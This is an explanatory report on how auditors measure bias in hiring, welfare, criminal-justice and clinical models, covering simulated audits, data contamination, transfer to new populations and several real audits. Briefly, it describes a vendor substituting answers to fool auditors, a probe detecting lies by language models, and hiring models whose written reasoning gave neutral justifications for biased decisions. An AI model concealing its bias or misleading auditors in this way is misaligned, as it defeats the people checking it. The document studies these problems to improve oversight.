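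**Counts with added noise.** Tables of counts were much more reliable, even when the researchers added a random number to each count. This technique, called differential privacy, limits what anyone can learn from the table about a particular person. A setting called the privacy budget, ε, controls the amount of noise. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues used, the noise changes each count by an average of 1/ε people, which is 2 people when ε is 0.5 and 20 people when ε is 0.05. In the running example, an error of 20 in the number selected from Group A would change its selection rate from 0.40 to 0.38 or 0.42.

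With more than 5,000 people, the tables gave reliable estimates even when ε was 0.05. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 or higher. Giving small groups strong privacy therefore makes it difficult to measure their treatment accurately.

An auditor who saw only counts could measure a gap better than one who had thousands of flawed individual records. But the auditor can't use a table of counts to compare groups that the vendor left out or to look for the cause of a gap. Zaccour and colleagues suggest that organisations should routinely publish such tables, but they want auditors to have individual records too.

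Under good conditions, estimates from a trained copy of the model were as reliable as those from the model itself for the same number of test records. But the auditor had to use 70 per cent of the records to train the copy, which left fewer for testing. To get 90 per cent of estimates inside the original range, the auditor of the parole model would have needed about 160 per cent more records. When one feature was missing, only 25 per cent of estimates from the copy stayed inside the range, compared with 60 per cent when the auditor could query the model.

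The simulated auditor's records also came from the same dataset as the vendor's training data, an advantage that a buyer usually lacks. An employer that trained a copy of the model on its own job applications would be using data from different people, so the copy's fairness gap could be quite different from that of the vendor's model.

### Whether access can replace data

Goyal and colleagues let the simulated auditor look inside the model while varying the amount of data. Cen co-wrote their November 2026 paper, so it partly tests her earlier position.

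The researchers trained 1,650 small neural networks to make yes-or-no decisions about artificial people. Each model learned from 5,000 such people and used five facts about each person, including the person's group. Another neural network, called a probe, took the place of a human auditor. It estimated a model's demographic parity gap from a batch of queries and the model's responses. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 of the models, using the true gaps as the correct answers, and tested it on 253 others.

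They varied the number of queries, the level of access and the size of the probe, which represents the auditor's computing power. The last column of the table shows how much increasing each one reduced the average error. A reduction of 0.05 means the estimates were on average 5 percentage points closer to the true gap.

| Resource | Range tested | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 0.04 to 0.10, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
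| Computing power | Probes with 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access | Decisions only, then raw scores, then three layers of internal values | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The small benefit from access makes sense because the model's outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap, and the main limit is how many outputs the auditor has. Internal values helped most when the probe was small and there were many queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, decisions alone were enough for an accurate estimate.

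The benefit from computing power is harder to apply to real audits. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's takes almost no computing power. With 50 people from each group and the selection rates in the running example, the result would be wrong by about 0.08 on average. The probe needs more power because it has to learn how to turn a long list of people's details into an estimate. It can use patterns from the 1,155 models it learned from, but a real auditor is unlikely to have a thousand similar models with known gaps. The benefit therefore doesn't show that an employer needs powerful computers to check a hiring product.

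The experiment also stopped at 100 queries, while the employer in the example has 2,000 applications. With that many, internal access would probably add even less to the estimate of the selection gap.

Logits, a model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities, may still be worth requesting because they can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies audits that stop once the evidence is strong enough for a verdict. For one model, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 people when it saw only decisions, but 708 when it saw logits. In a test with a much larger disparity, it needed 191 people when it saw decisions, 94 when it saw scores and 77 when it saw logits.

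Scores carry more information than decisions, but equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose half of Group A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in Group B scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.6 selects half of Group A and nobody from Group B. The paper therefore treats audits that use scores as approximations of an audit of decisions.

### Detecting substituted answers

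Access mattered much more when Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell if the answers were genuine. In this experiment, a dishonest vendor sometimes answered a query with the model's output for a different person. The researchers trained 1,500 more models. For each substitution, they chose a person with similar details for whom the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

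The probe had to distinguish substituted answers from honest ones. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. When the probe was given only decisions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "reject" for one applicant is identical to a "reject" for another.

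Access to the raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average. The layer of internal values nearest the output added 0.06, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input, which probably keeps details about the person that later layers discard, added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely made a difference.

These gains bring the average score to only about 0.69, which means the probe would still rate an honest answer as more suspicious than a substituted one about 31 per cent of the time. The result also depends on how carefully the vendor chooses its substitutes. When the substitute was simply the most similar person with the opposite decision, that person was usually close to the model's cutoff. The model's low confidence then revealed the substitution, and the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

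Goyal and colleagues argue that a vendor would find it harder to fake several layers of internal values than to change one answer. But their simulated vendor passed on real internal values for the wrong person instead of faking them. The auditor also had no other source to check the vendor's answers against. An employer that has saved the product's decisions about real applicants can check those decisions for differences, as described earlier, without seeing inside the model.

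A third experiment tested how access affected the probe's ability to detect lies by four much larger language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. With one layer of internal values and 100 example conversations, the probe scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 conversations and no internal values. But even with full access and all the data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the researchers tested it on kinds of lies it hadn't learned from. For some kinds of lies, more access made the results worse. Internal access can therefore lead an auditor to rely on signs that are useful in one setting but not another.

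### Access for different purposes

The simulations mostly support Cen and Alur on measuring a gap between groups. Small samples and flawed records caused large errors, and access to internal values did little to reduce them. An employer with limited bargaining power would therefore gain more from asking its vendor for complete records, including each person's group and the model's original answers, than from asking for the model's parameters. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate, with auditors allowed more queries to make up for less access.

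More queries can't always make up for limited access. In the test with substituted answers, no number of queries was enough when the auditor saw only the model's decisions. This result supports Casper and colleagues' warning that a vendor could manipulate black-box tests, although internal access isn't the only defence.

The simulations don't test the rest of Casper and colleagues' case, because no simulated auditor tried to explain why a model treated groups differently or to find a less discriminatory alternative. None could examine the vendor's training data, code or internal test results. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could use the same method to study access to resources such as training data and internal documents. For example, researchers could train some models on too few records from one group and others on biased labels, then see whether auditors who have the training data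 identify the cause more often than those who don't.

The fairness experiments also used simpler models than many buyers face. The models Goyal and colleagues trained for them had five inputs and Zaccour and colleagues' models had 18 or 19, whereas a hiring product may read whole résumés. Both studies compared two groups at a time, so they don't show how well an auditor could check smaller groups, such as older women with disabilities. Goyal and colleagues measured only the demographic parity gap. Zaccour and colleagues also compared error rates, but they treated the recorded outcomes as correct, so their results don't show how label bias would affect an audit. They also tested each data problem separately, and they think a dataset with several would probably be unusable.

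## Held-out data and tests on new populations

In the simulated audits, the test records came from the same dataset as the vendor's training records. An employer checking a real product has to choose whose records to use, and that choice limits what the employer can learn from the check.

### Four sources of test records

| Test records | What they can establish before first use | What they leave open |
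|---|---|---|
| The vendor's held-out data | How the model treats groups among people like those it learned from | Results for the employer's own applicants |
| Records pooled from the vendor's other customers | How the product has treated groups in live use, including groups too small to study at one customer | Results at any single customer |
| The employer's own past records | Results for the employer's applicants at its own cutoff | Whether the people it rejected would have done well, and whether future applicants will be similar |
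| Constructed test cases | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the answer | How large the gap is among real applicants |

The vendor's held-out data may contain very few people from groups that matter to the buyer. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, studied models that predict which heart failure patients will die in hospital. Their dataset from a Boston medical centre had 43,663 hospital stays, but only 45 were by Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, and about six of those ended in death. A vendor that kept a fifth of these records for testing would test the model on about nine stays from this group. At Stanford's hospitals in California, the same group had 1,053 stays in four years.

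Pooling records from several customers gives a larger sample, but the combined result can be misleading. In this invented example, the product disadvantages Group B at both customers.

| Customer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's rate ÷ Group A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective law firm | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Expanding retailer | 120 of 200 (60%) | 336 of 800 (42%) | 0.70 |
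| Both together | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 364 of 1,000 (36%) | 1.30 |

The pooled figures seem to favour Group B because most of its members applied to the retailer, which accepts more people. An auditor can avoid being misled by asking for a separate table for each customer. This matters wherever employers may rely on pooled data, as New York's rules sometimes allow.

The employer's own records represent its applicants best, but they often lack outcomes. If the employer judged success by job performance instead of a panel's opinion, it would know the outcome only for people it had hired. Suppose its recruiters had hired only exceptional applicants from Group B. The model would probably select most of those people too, so its true positive rate for Group B would look high, but this wouldn't show how it treats the group's qualified but unexceptional applicants. Selection rates don't have this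 problem because they don't depend on outcomes.

Constructed test cases can separate the effect of an applicant's apparent group from the effect of qualifications. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, with names, pronouns and similar details changed to suggest one of four races and one of two genders. Eight language models then rated the applications from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants with the same qualifications.

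The researchers also had one of the models, GPT-3.5, rate the original applications. Black applicants were more likely than white applicants to get a 5, but less likely to get at least a 4. These gaps might reflect real differences in experience, an explanation the constructed versions rule out.

Passing a name-swapping test gives limited assurance, because a product that deletes names before scoring would pass automatically. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, colleges and other obvious clues to race and gender, a simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from the remaining text, and the impact ratios hardly changed.

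### Whether the records were really held out

If the vendor trained its model on some of the test records, the model may have memorised their outcomes. Suppose the running example's model gives the recorded answer for every applicant it has seen before. Its true positive rates for new applicants are 0.70 for Group A and 0.65 for Group B. If 40 per cent of each group's test records were also in the training data, the measured rates would be:

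Group A: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82

Group B: 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.79

The measured gap would shrink from 0.05 to 0.03. If the overlap affected only Group A, the gap would grow to 0.17. Overlap can therefore hide or exaggerate a disparity, depending on whose records the vendor used.

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test records and near-copies of them. Without the data, the auditor has to infer any overlap from the model's behaviour, and the model could answer correctly with or without having memorised a record. This is a particular problem for language models, because developers train them on huge collections of text that may include published tests.

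Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked how well three methods detect such overlap. Most of the tests they used measured knowledge and reasoning rather than fairness, but the detection problem is the same. Across 25 language models, the methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 per cent.

The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect records with similar records that the model was definitely not trained on. If the model consistently predicts the suspect records better, it was probably trained on them. The second, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates artificial records to compare against. The third, CoDeC, places another record from the same dataset before each suspect record. This usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text, so a lack of improvement suggests that the model was trained on the dataset.

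In a trial with 2,000 documents per dataset, about the size of a typical published test, LLM Dataset Inference correctly judged whether a model had been trained on a dataset in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC was right in 16 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC flagged every dataset as training data, including the ones the models hadn't seen. LLM Dataset Inference was the most accurate, but it requires the auditor to already have records that the vendor didn't use, and which records the vendor used is what the auditor is trying to find out. It also sometimes reported training that hadn't happened when those comparison records differed in other ways from the records being tested.

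A negative result can also mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest overlap that an auditor has an 80 per cent chance of detecting:

Smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of test records, and e measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen records. It is the difference between their average detection scores, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen records' scores. With 2,000 records and e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share is 11 per cent. If the model behaves identically on both kinds, e is 0 and no number of records is enough. The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to plan small tests, the planned sample sizes failed in all nine cases that met their basic validity checks.

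Proving that a vendor trained on a particular record is even harder. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that such a proof requires knowing how often the method would implicate a developer who hadn't used the record, and that the usual methods can't establish this rate. The paper makes exceptions for random text planted in the data before the developer collected it, for watermarked data, and for cases where someone can extract the data from the model.

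An employer can avoid most of these difficulties by using new records. Applications that arrive during a trial of a fixed version can't have been in that version's training data. The employer should keep the outcomes to itself, or the vendor could train the next version on them.

### Simple bias tests and realistic hiring tasks

Even an uncontaminated test may measure the wrong behaviour. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short tests of gender stereotypes with longer writing tasks in *Bias in Language Models*. One short test asked whether "she" in a sentence referred to the physician or the secretary. The writing tasks were bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. Of the seven models tested, the least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. Results on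 the three writing tasks were also largely unrelated to one another. Seven models is a small sample and none of the tasks involved hiring, but a buyer has little reason to assume that a general bias score predicts how a product will treat job applicants.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés with different names and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the hiring task, this instruction kept bias very low. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

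The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias, because it gave neutral justifications for biased decisions. Removing names didn't eliminate the bias, because the models also responded to membership in an alumni network at a historically Black college.

Karvonen and Marks located the patterns in the model's internal values that distinguish race and gender, then moved the internal values for each applicant to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. The method requires access to the model's internal values, so an employer that only receives the model's answers would need its vendor to apply it.

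Anonymised résumés can still contain clues to an applicant's ethnicity and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added subtle social and cultural details to 100 neutral résumés, producing 4,000 versions that suggested four Singaporean ethnic groups and two genders. Across 18 language models, the languages an applicant spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped reveal gender. Asking the models to explain their decisions sometimes increased the bias.

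Old results may not apply to a new model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models from several companies on 24,024 pairs of applications and found that the direction of bias had reversed between model generations. An employer would learn more from a test that uses its own job descriptions, instructions and cutoff on the current version than from any published score.

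### Moving a finished model to new patients

Hospitals have more data on real outcomes than most employers, so researchers there can test how a finished model performs on a new population. For a long time they mostly measured accuracy. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four widely used models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Other researchers had tested all four on new populations, but none had compared the results for Black and white patients.

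Several members of the same team then made that comparison in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024), using records of 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida. One of their models, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance programmes, uses age and more than 100 medical variables. The researchers applied it with its published settings, then retrained it on half of the relevant local records and tested it on the other half.

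In the table, ranking accuracy is the probability that, for a randomly chosen pair of one patient who returned and one who didn't, the model gives the higher risk score to the patient who returned. Guessing would score 0.50. The false alarm rows give false positive rates.

| | Maryland, unchanged | Maryland, retrained | Florida, unchanged | Florida, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
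| Readmissions missed, white patients | 34% | 31% | 47% | 41% |
| Readmissions missed, Black patients | 24% | 26% | 28% | 28% |
| False alarms, white patients | 43% | 31% | 34% | 30% |
| False alarms, Black patients | 54% | 35% | 47% | 38% |

Retraining reduced the racial gap in missed readmissions from 10 to 5 percentage points in Maryland and from 18 to 13 in Florida. The gap in false alarms fell from 11 to 4 points in Maryland and from 13 to 8 in Florida. (The researchers calculated these gaps before rounding, so one differs slightly from the table.) Income gaps changed less, and in Florida the income gap in false alarms stayed at 4 points.

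This is good evidence that local retraining can improve accuracy and fairness together, but a single hospital might not achieve the same result. The Maryland model was trained on more than 350,000 hospital stays, and retraining required the model's full list of variables, which CMS publishes but a commercial vendor might not.

The choice of model also mattered. The HOSPITAL score, a simpler tool that the researchers used without retraining, had a racial gap in false alarms of only 2 points in both states. But it missed 73 per cent of readmissions in Maryland and 68 per cent in Florida. Two of its usual inputs weren't in the data, so the complete version might do better.

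The CMS model misses more readmissions among white patients, but Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that it disadvantages them. Black patients in the study had more chronic illnesses, and earlier research suggests that they are more likely to delay or go without care. Some of those counted as false positives may have needed to return to hospital but didn't. This is a form of label bias, as in a well-known care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need.

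The state averages also hid large differences between hospitals. Racial gaps were generally smaller in hospitals with more Black patients, and for two of the models the gap reversed in Florida hospitals where more than half the patients were Black. A hospital therefore can't assume its own gap matches the state's.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether medical imaging models that are fair at one hospital stay fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using methods designed to reduce unfairness for many of them, and tested the models on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too.

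Fairness was much less consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute examined, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in the two settings had only a weak positive correlation. The correlation was 0.98 for gaps between age groups in diagnosing fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps between groups defined by sex and race in diagnosing collapsed lungs.

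One model, trained at Stanford to identify X-rays with no sign of disease, had almost the same error rate for women and men there. In Boston, it wrongly classified sick women as healthy more often than sick men, by 3.2 percentage points. The gap appeared because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues found that, on average, choosing models whose internal values contained the least information about patients' demographics gave fairer results elsewhere than choosing those with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. This method requires access to the model's internal values, so a vendor can use it but a buyer with black-box access can't.

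*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) tested a Stanford model on patients in the US veterans' health system. The model predicts which patients will still be getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. This happened to 15 per cent of the Stanford patients and 34 per cent of the veterans. Ranking accuracy fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among the veterans, then rose to 0.82 after the model was retrained on veterans' records.

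The unchanged model ranked all groups about equally well at Stanford, but among veterans it did worse for people who had taken opioids before surgery (0.63) than for those who hadn't (0.68). A difference between these two groups remained after retraining. The model also ranked Hispanic veterans slightly less accurately than others (0.68 compared with 0.70). The Stanford test had only 8,301 patients, compared with 397,150 veterans, so a gap that small could have gone undetected at Stanford.

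Kumar and Rose tested whether vendors could prepare for new populations by giving more weight to small groups, or by adding copied or synthetic patient records from those groups to the training data. None of these methods consistently improved ranking accuracy for those groups, whether the model was trained on Boston records or earlier Stanford records.

In a test on recent Stanford patients, an equation that hospitals still use to estimate the risk of death from heart failure was right 93 to 96 per cent of the time, but at the cutoff used in the test it identified none of the patients who died, in any racial group. Because few patients die, a model can be highly accurate by predicting that everyone will survive. Such a model also has no demographic parity gap and satisfies equalized odds, so an auditor should check that a model is useful before judging it fair.

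A model that performs poorly at a new hospital may still work well for some patients there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates new patients who resemble the original ones from those who don't, and finds that prediction errors rise as patients become less similar. A hospital could use this approach to decide which patients the model suits, but it would need information from the vendor about the original population.

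Buyers often have no such evidence. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a model at an outside centre, and 11 compared results between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 percentage points.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

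Only two of Yang and colleagues' six X-ray collections recorded patients' race. Employers also lack demographic data when applicants decline to state their race or sex, or when the law limits what they may be asked. Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of incomplete demographic data, note that job applicants may withhold their gender when applying in a field dominated by the opposite sex. The people who answer may therefore differ from those who don't.

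Auditors sometimes infer the missing information from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on both:

Pr(group | surname, area) ∝ Pr(group | surname) × Pr(area | group)

Suppose 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to Group B and 40 per cent to Group A. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 members of Group B and 3 in 1,000 members of Group A live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for Group B and 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for Group A. The applicant's chance of belonging to Group B is therefore 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0012), or one in three. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

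If the auditor assigns each person to the likelier group, some assignments will be wrong. When the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's decisions, they make the gap look smaller:

Measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "Group A" wrongly assigned − share of "Group B" wrongly assigned)

With 10 per cent wrong in each, the running example's gap of 0.08 would appear as 0.064.

But mistakes often depend on facts that affect the decision. Suppose 200 of Group B's 1,000 applicants live in mostly Group A neighbourhoods, and the method assigns them to Group A. These 200 went to better-funded schools, and the model selects 100 of them. The 800 people still assigned to Group B have a selection rate of 220/800 = 0.275, while the 1,200 assigned to Group A have a rate of 500/1,200 = 0.417. The measured gap is 0.14, although the true gap is still 0.08.

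*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analysed how inferring people's groups distorts the measured disparity. In mortgage applications, with location as a stand-in for race, assigning people to a single group generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on how confident the method had to be before assigning someone. The paper proposed counting each person partly towards each group, so that an applicant with a one-third probability of being in Group B would count as one-third of a person in that group. This tended to understate the disparity instead. The size of the error depends on whether the model treats members of different groups differently when they have the same name and address information, which the auditor can't observe.

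Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the full range of gaps between groups that is consistent with the data. Suppose an auditor uses names and addresses to divide 2,000 applicants into two sets of 1,000. The first set is 95 per cent Group A, and the model selects 400 people from it. The second is 95 per cent Group B, and the model selects 320. Nobody knows which 50 people in each set are the exceptions.

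At one extreme, the model selected all 50 Group A members in the second set and none of the 50 Group B members in the first. Group A's selection rate would then be 450/1,000 and Group B's 270/1,000, a gap of 0.18 in Group A's favour. At the other extreme, the rates would be 350/1,000 and 370/1,000, a gap of 0.02 in Group B's favour. If each set were only 70 per cent one group, the gap could be anywhere from 0.68 in Group A's favour to 0.52 in Group B's.

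These ranges don't include sampling error, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow them. An auditor can narrow them with better information about people's groups, or with an assumption about how differently the model treats people whose names and addresses give the same probabilities.

An employer that deletes names and addresses from its records to prevent discrimination can no longer use them to measure it. Gaebler and colleagues' experiment with redacted applications suggests that a language model could still infer race and gender from the rest of the text. It is safer to withhold names and addresses from the model but keep them, or applicants' own answers about their demographic group, in a separate file for the auditor.

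## Audits of real systems at different levels of access

Auditors of real systems have to work with whatever they can request, find or negotiate, and nobody can tell them the true gap, whereas researchers running a simulation decide what the auditor may see and already know the gap. The seven audits below, ordered roughly from least access to most, reached very different kinds of conclusion.

### Summary tables and public records

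The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles for finding fraud in childcare benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, mentioned earlier, had only summary tables. Such tables can show that officials checked one group more often than another and whether the extra checks found more errors, but not why the group was checked more often. The model might have used nationality directly or something correlated with it, such as low income, or officials might have added cases of their own. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which has legal powers to demand information, reported in 2020 that the risk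 model did use Dutch nationality as an indicator.

ProPublica's journalists used individual records to examine COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Its vendor, Northpointe, derived the score from 137 questions and kept the exact calculations secret. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the journalists used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom one county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They then downloaded about 80,000 public criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent had matching errors.

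They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk", and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
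| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows, which show that the score's mistakes went against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Northpointe rejected the analysis, arguing that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone. The last row shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

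These positions conflict for a mathematical reason. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, and v the share of its higher-risk members who do. Then, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017:

False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × true positive rate

Suppose the score flagged 63 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and 61 per cent of the people it flagged in each group reoffended. The false positive rate would still be about 43 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, because the reoffending rate is higher among Black defendants in the data. An imperfect score can't equalise all three rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

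Auditors' lack of access seems to explain only part of the dispute over COMPAS, although Zaccour and colleagues think it is the main cause of such disputes. If Northpointe had published its whole formula, the two sides would still have disagreed about which rate matters, but better access would have helped with other questions. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted for prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to reconstruct part of the formula and found that the score doesn't change linearly with age. This suggests that ProPublica adjusted for age incorrectly, and that the score doesn't necessarily depend on race once age is handled properly. The paper also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, which outsiders can't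 confirm without the formula.

The journalists also made a mistake in the follow-up data, which they had assembled themselves. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that they kept some reoffenders followed for less than two years but dropped comparable people who hadn't reoffended. This inflated the reoffending rates and the figures in the table's last row but didn't affect the false positive and false negative rates. Neither ProPublica nor its critics could correct any label bias in the records, which show arrests rather than crimes.

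### A formula without people, and a model with its training data

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores claimants to decide whom to investigate. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the model, but no claimant records. It calculated scores for invented households and found that low income, unemployment and receiving a disability benefit while working could all raise the score. Campaigners have since taken the agency to court.

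The campaigners had the opposite kind of access to ProPublica's. They could see exactly how changing one fact moved a score, but they couldn't count how many real claimants the model wrongly flagged, or compare its error rates for disabled and non-disabled people. The agency could have done both, but it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never audited the model for bias (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

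The city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists pursued the training data, the model file and the code for two years. They obtained all three through freedom of information law.

They found that the model was biased against women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. It also used social workers' impressions. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that it ranked people partly on their clothing, and Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that seeming shy to a social worker worsened a person's position. An outsider with black-box access might never have thought to test for shyness. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

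van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified these biases before using the model by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. If so, a buyer could learn a lot just by asking for a list of a model's features. Such a list can expose an obviously unsuitable input, but it can't show how much weight the input carries or how large the resulting gap is.

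Even with the full training data, the journalists couldn't reliably calculate how often the model would wrongly flag people in the wider welfare population, because the records described people the city had already chosen to investigate.

### An audit by invitation

Pymetrics, an American hiring-software company, gave Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University access to its source code and data. Applicants played computer games, and a model compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. The company tested each model against the four-fifths threshold before an employer used it. The researchers checked whether the software carried out this test and whether a mistake or deliberate tampering could bypass it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) reported that the system worked broadly as the company described.

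Critics questioned the audit's independence. Pymetrics paid for it, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. It wouldn't count as a third-party audit under Zaccour and colleagues' definition, which excludes contractors. But the researchers could read code that an uninvited outsider would not have seen, and they disclosed the arrangement.

The criticism of the audit's scope is more serious for a buyer. The audit checked whether the company kept its own promise about selection rates, but didn't establish whether the games identify people who will be good at the job. Selecting candidates at random would usually pass the four-fifths test too. An employer that read only "passed an independent audit" could easily assume the researchers had tested more than they did.

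### A health score that predicted the wrong outcome

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had richer records than any of these auditors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examines a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

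The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient and year, they had the model's score and the insurance claims behind it. They also had diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings and the cost of care in the following year. They knew that the vendor had trained the model to predict each patient's total medical cost. The model did not use race as an input.

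The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. Because the score was supposed to measure need, the researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

Average outcome for white patients with score R = average outcome for Black patients with score R

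The score looked fair when the outcome was cost. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

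The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including difficulty reaching care, less trust in doctors, and doctors' biases. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

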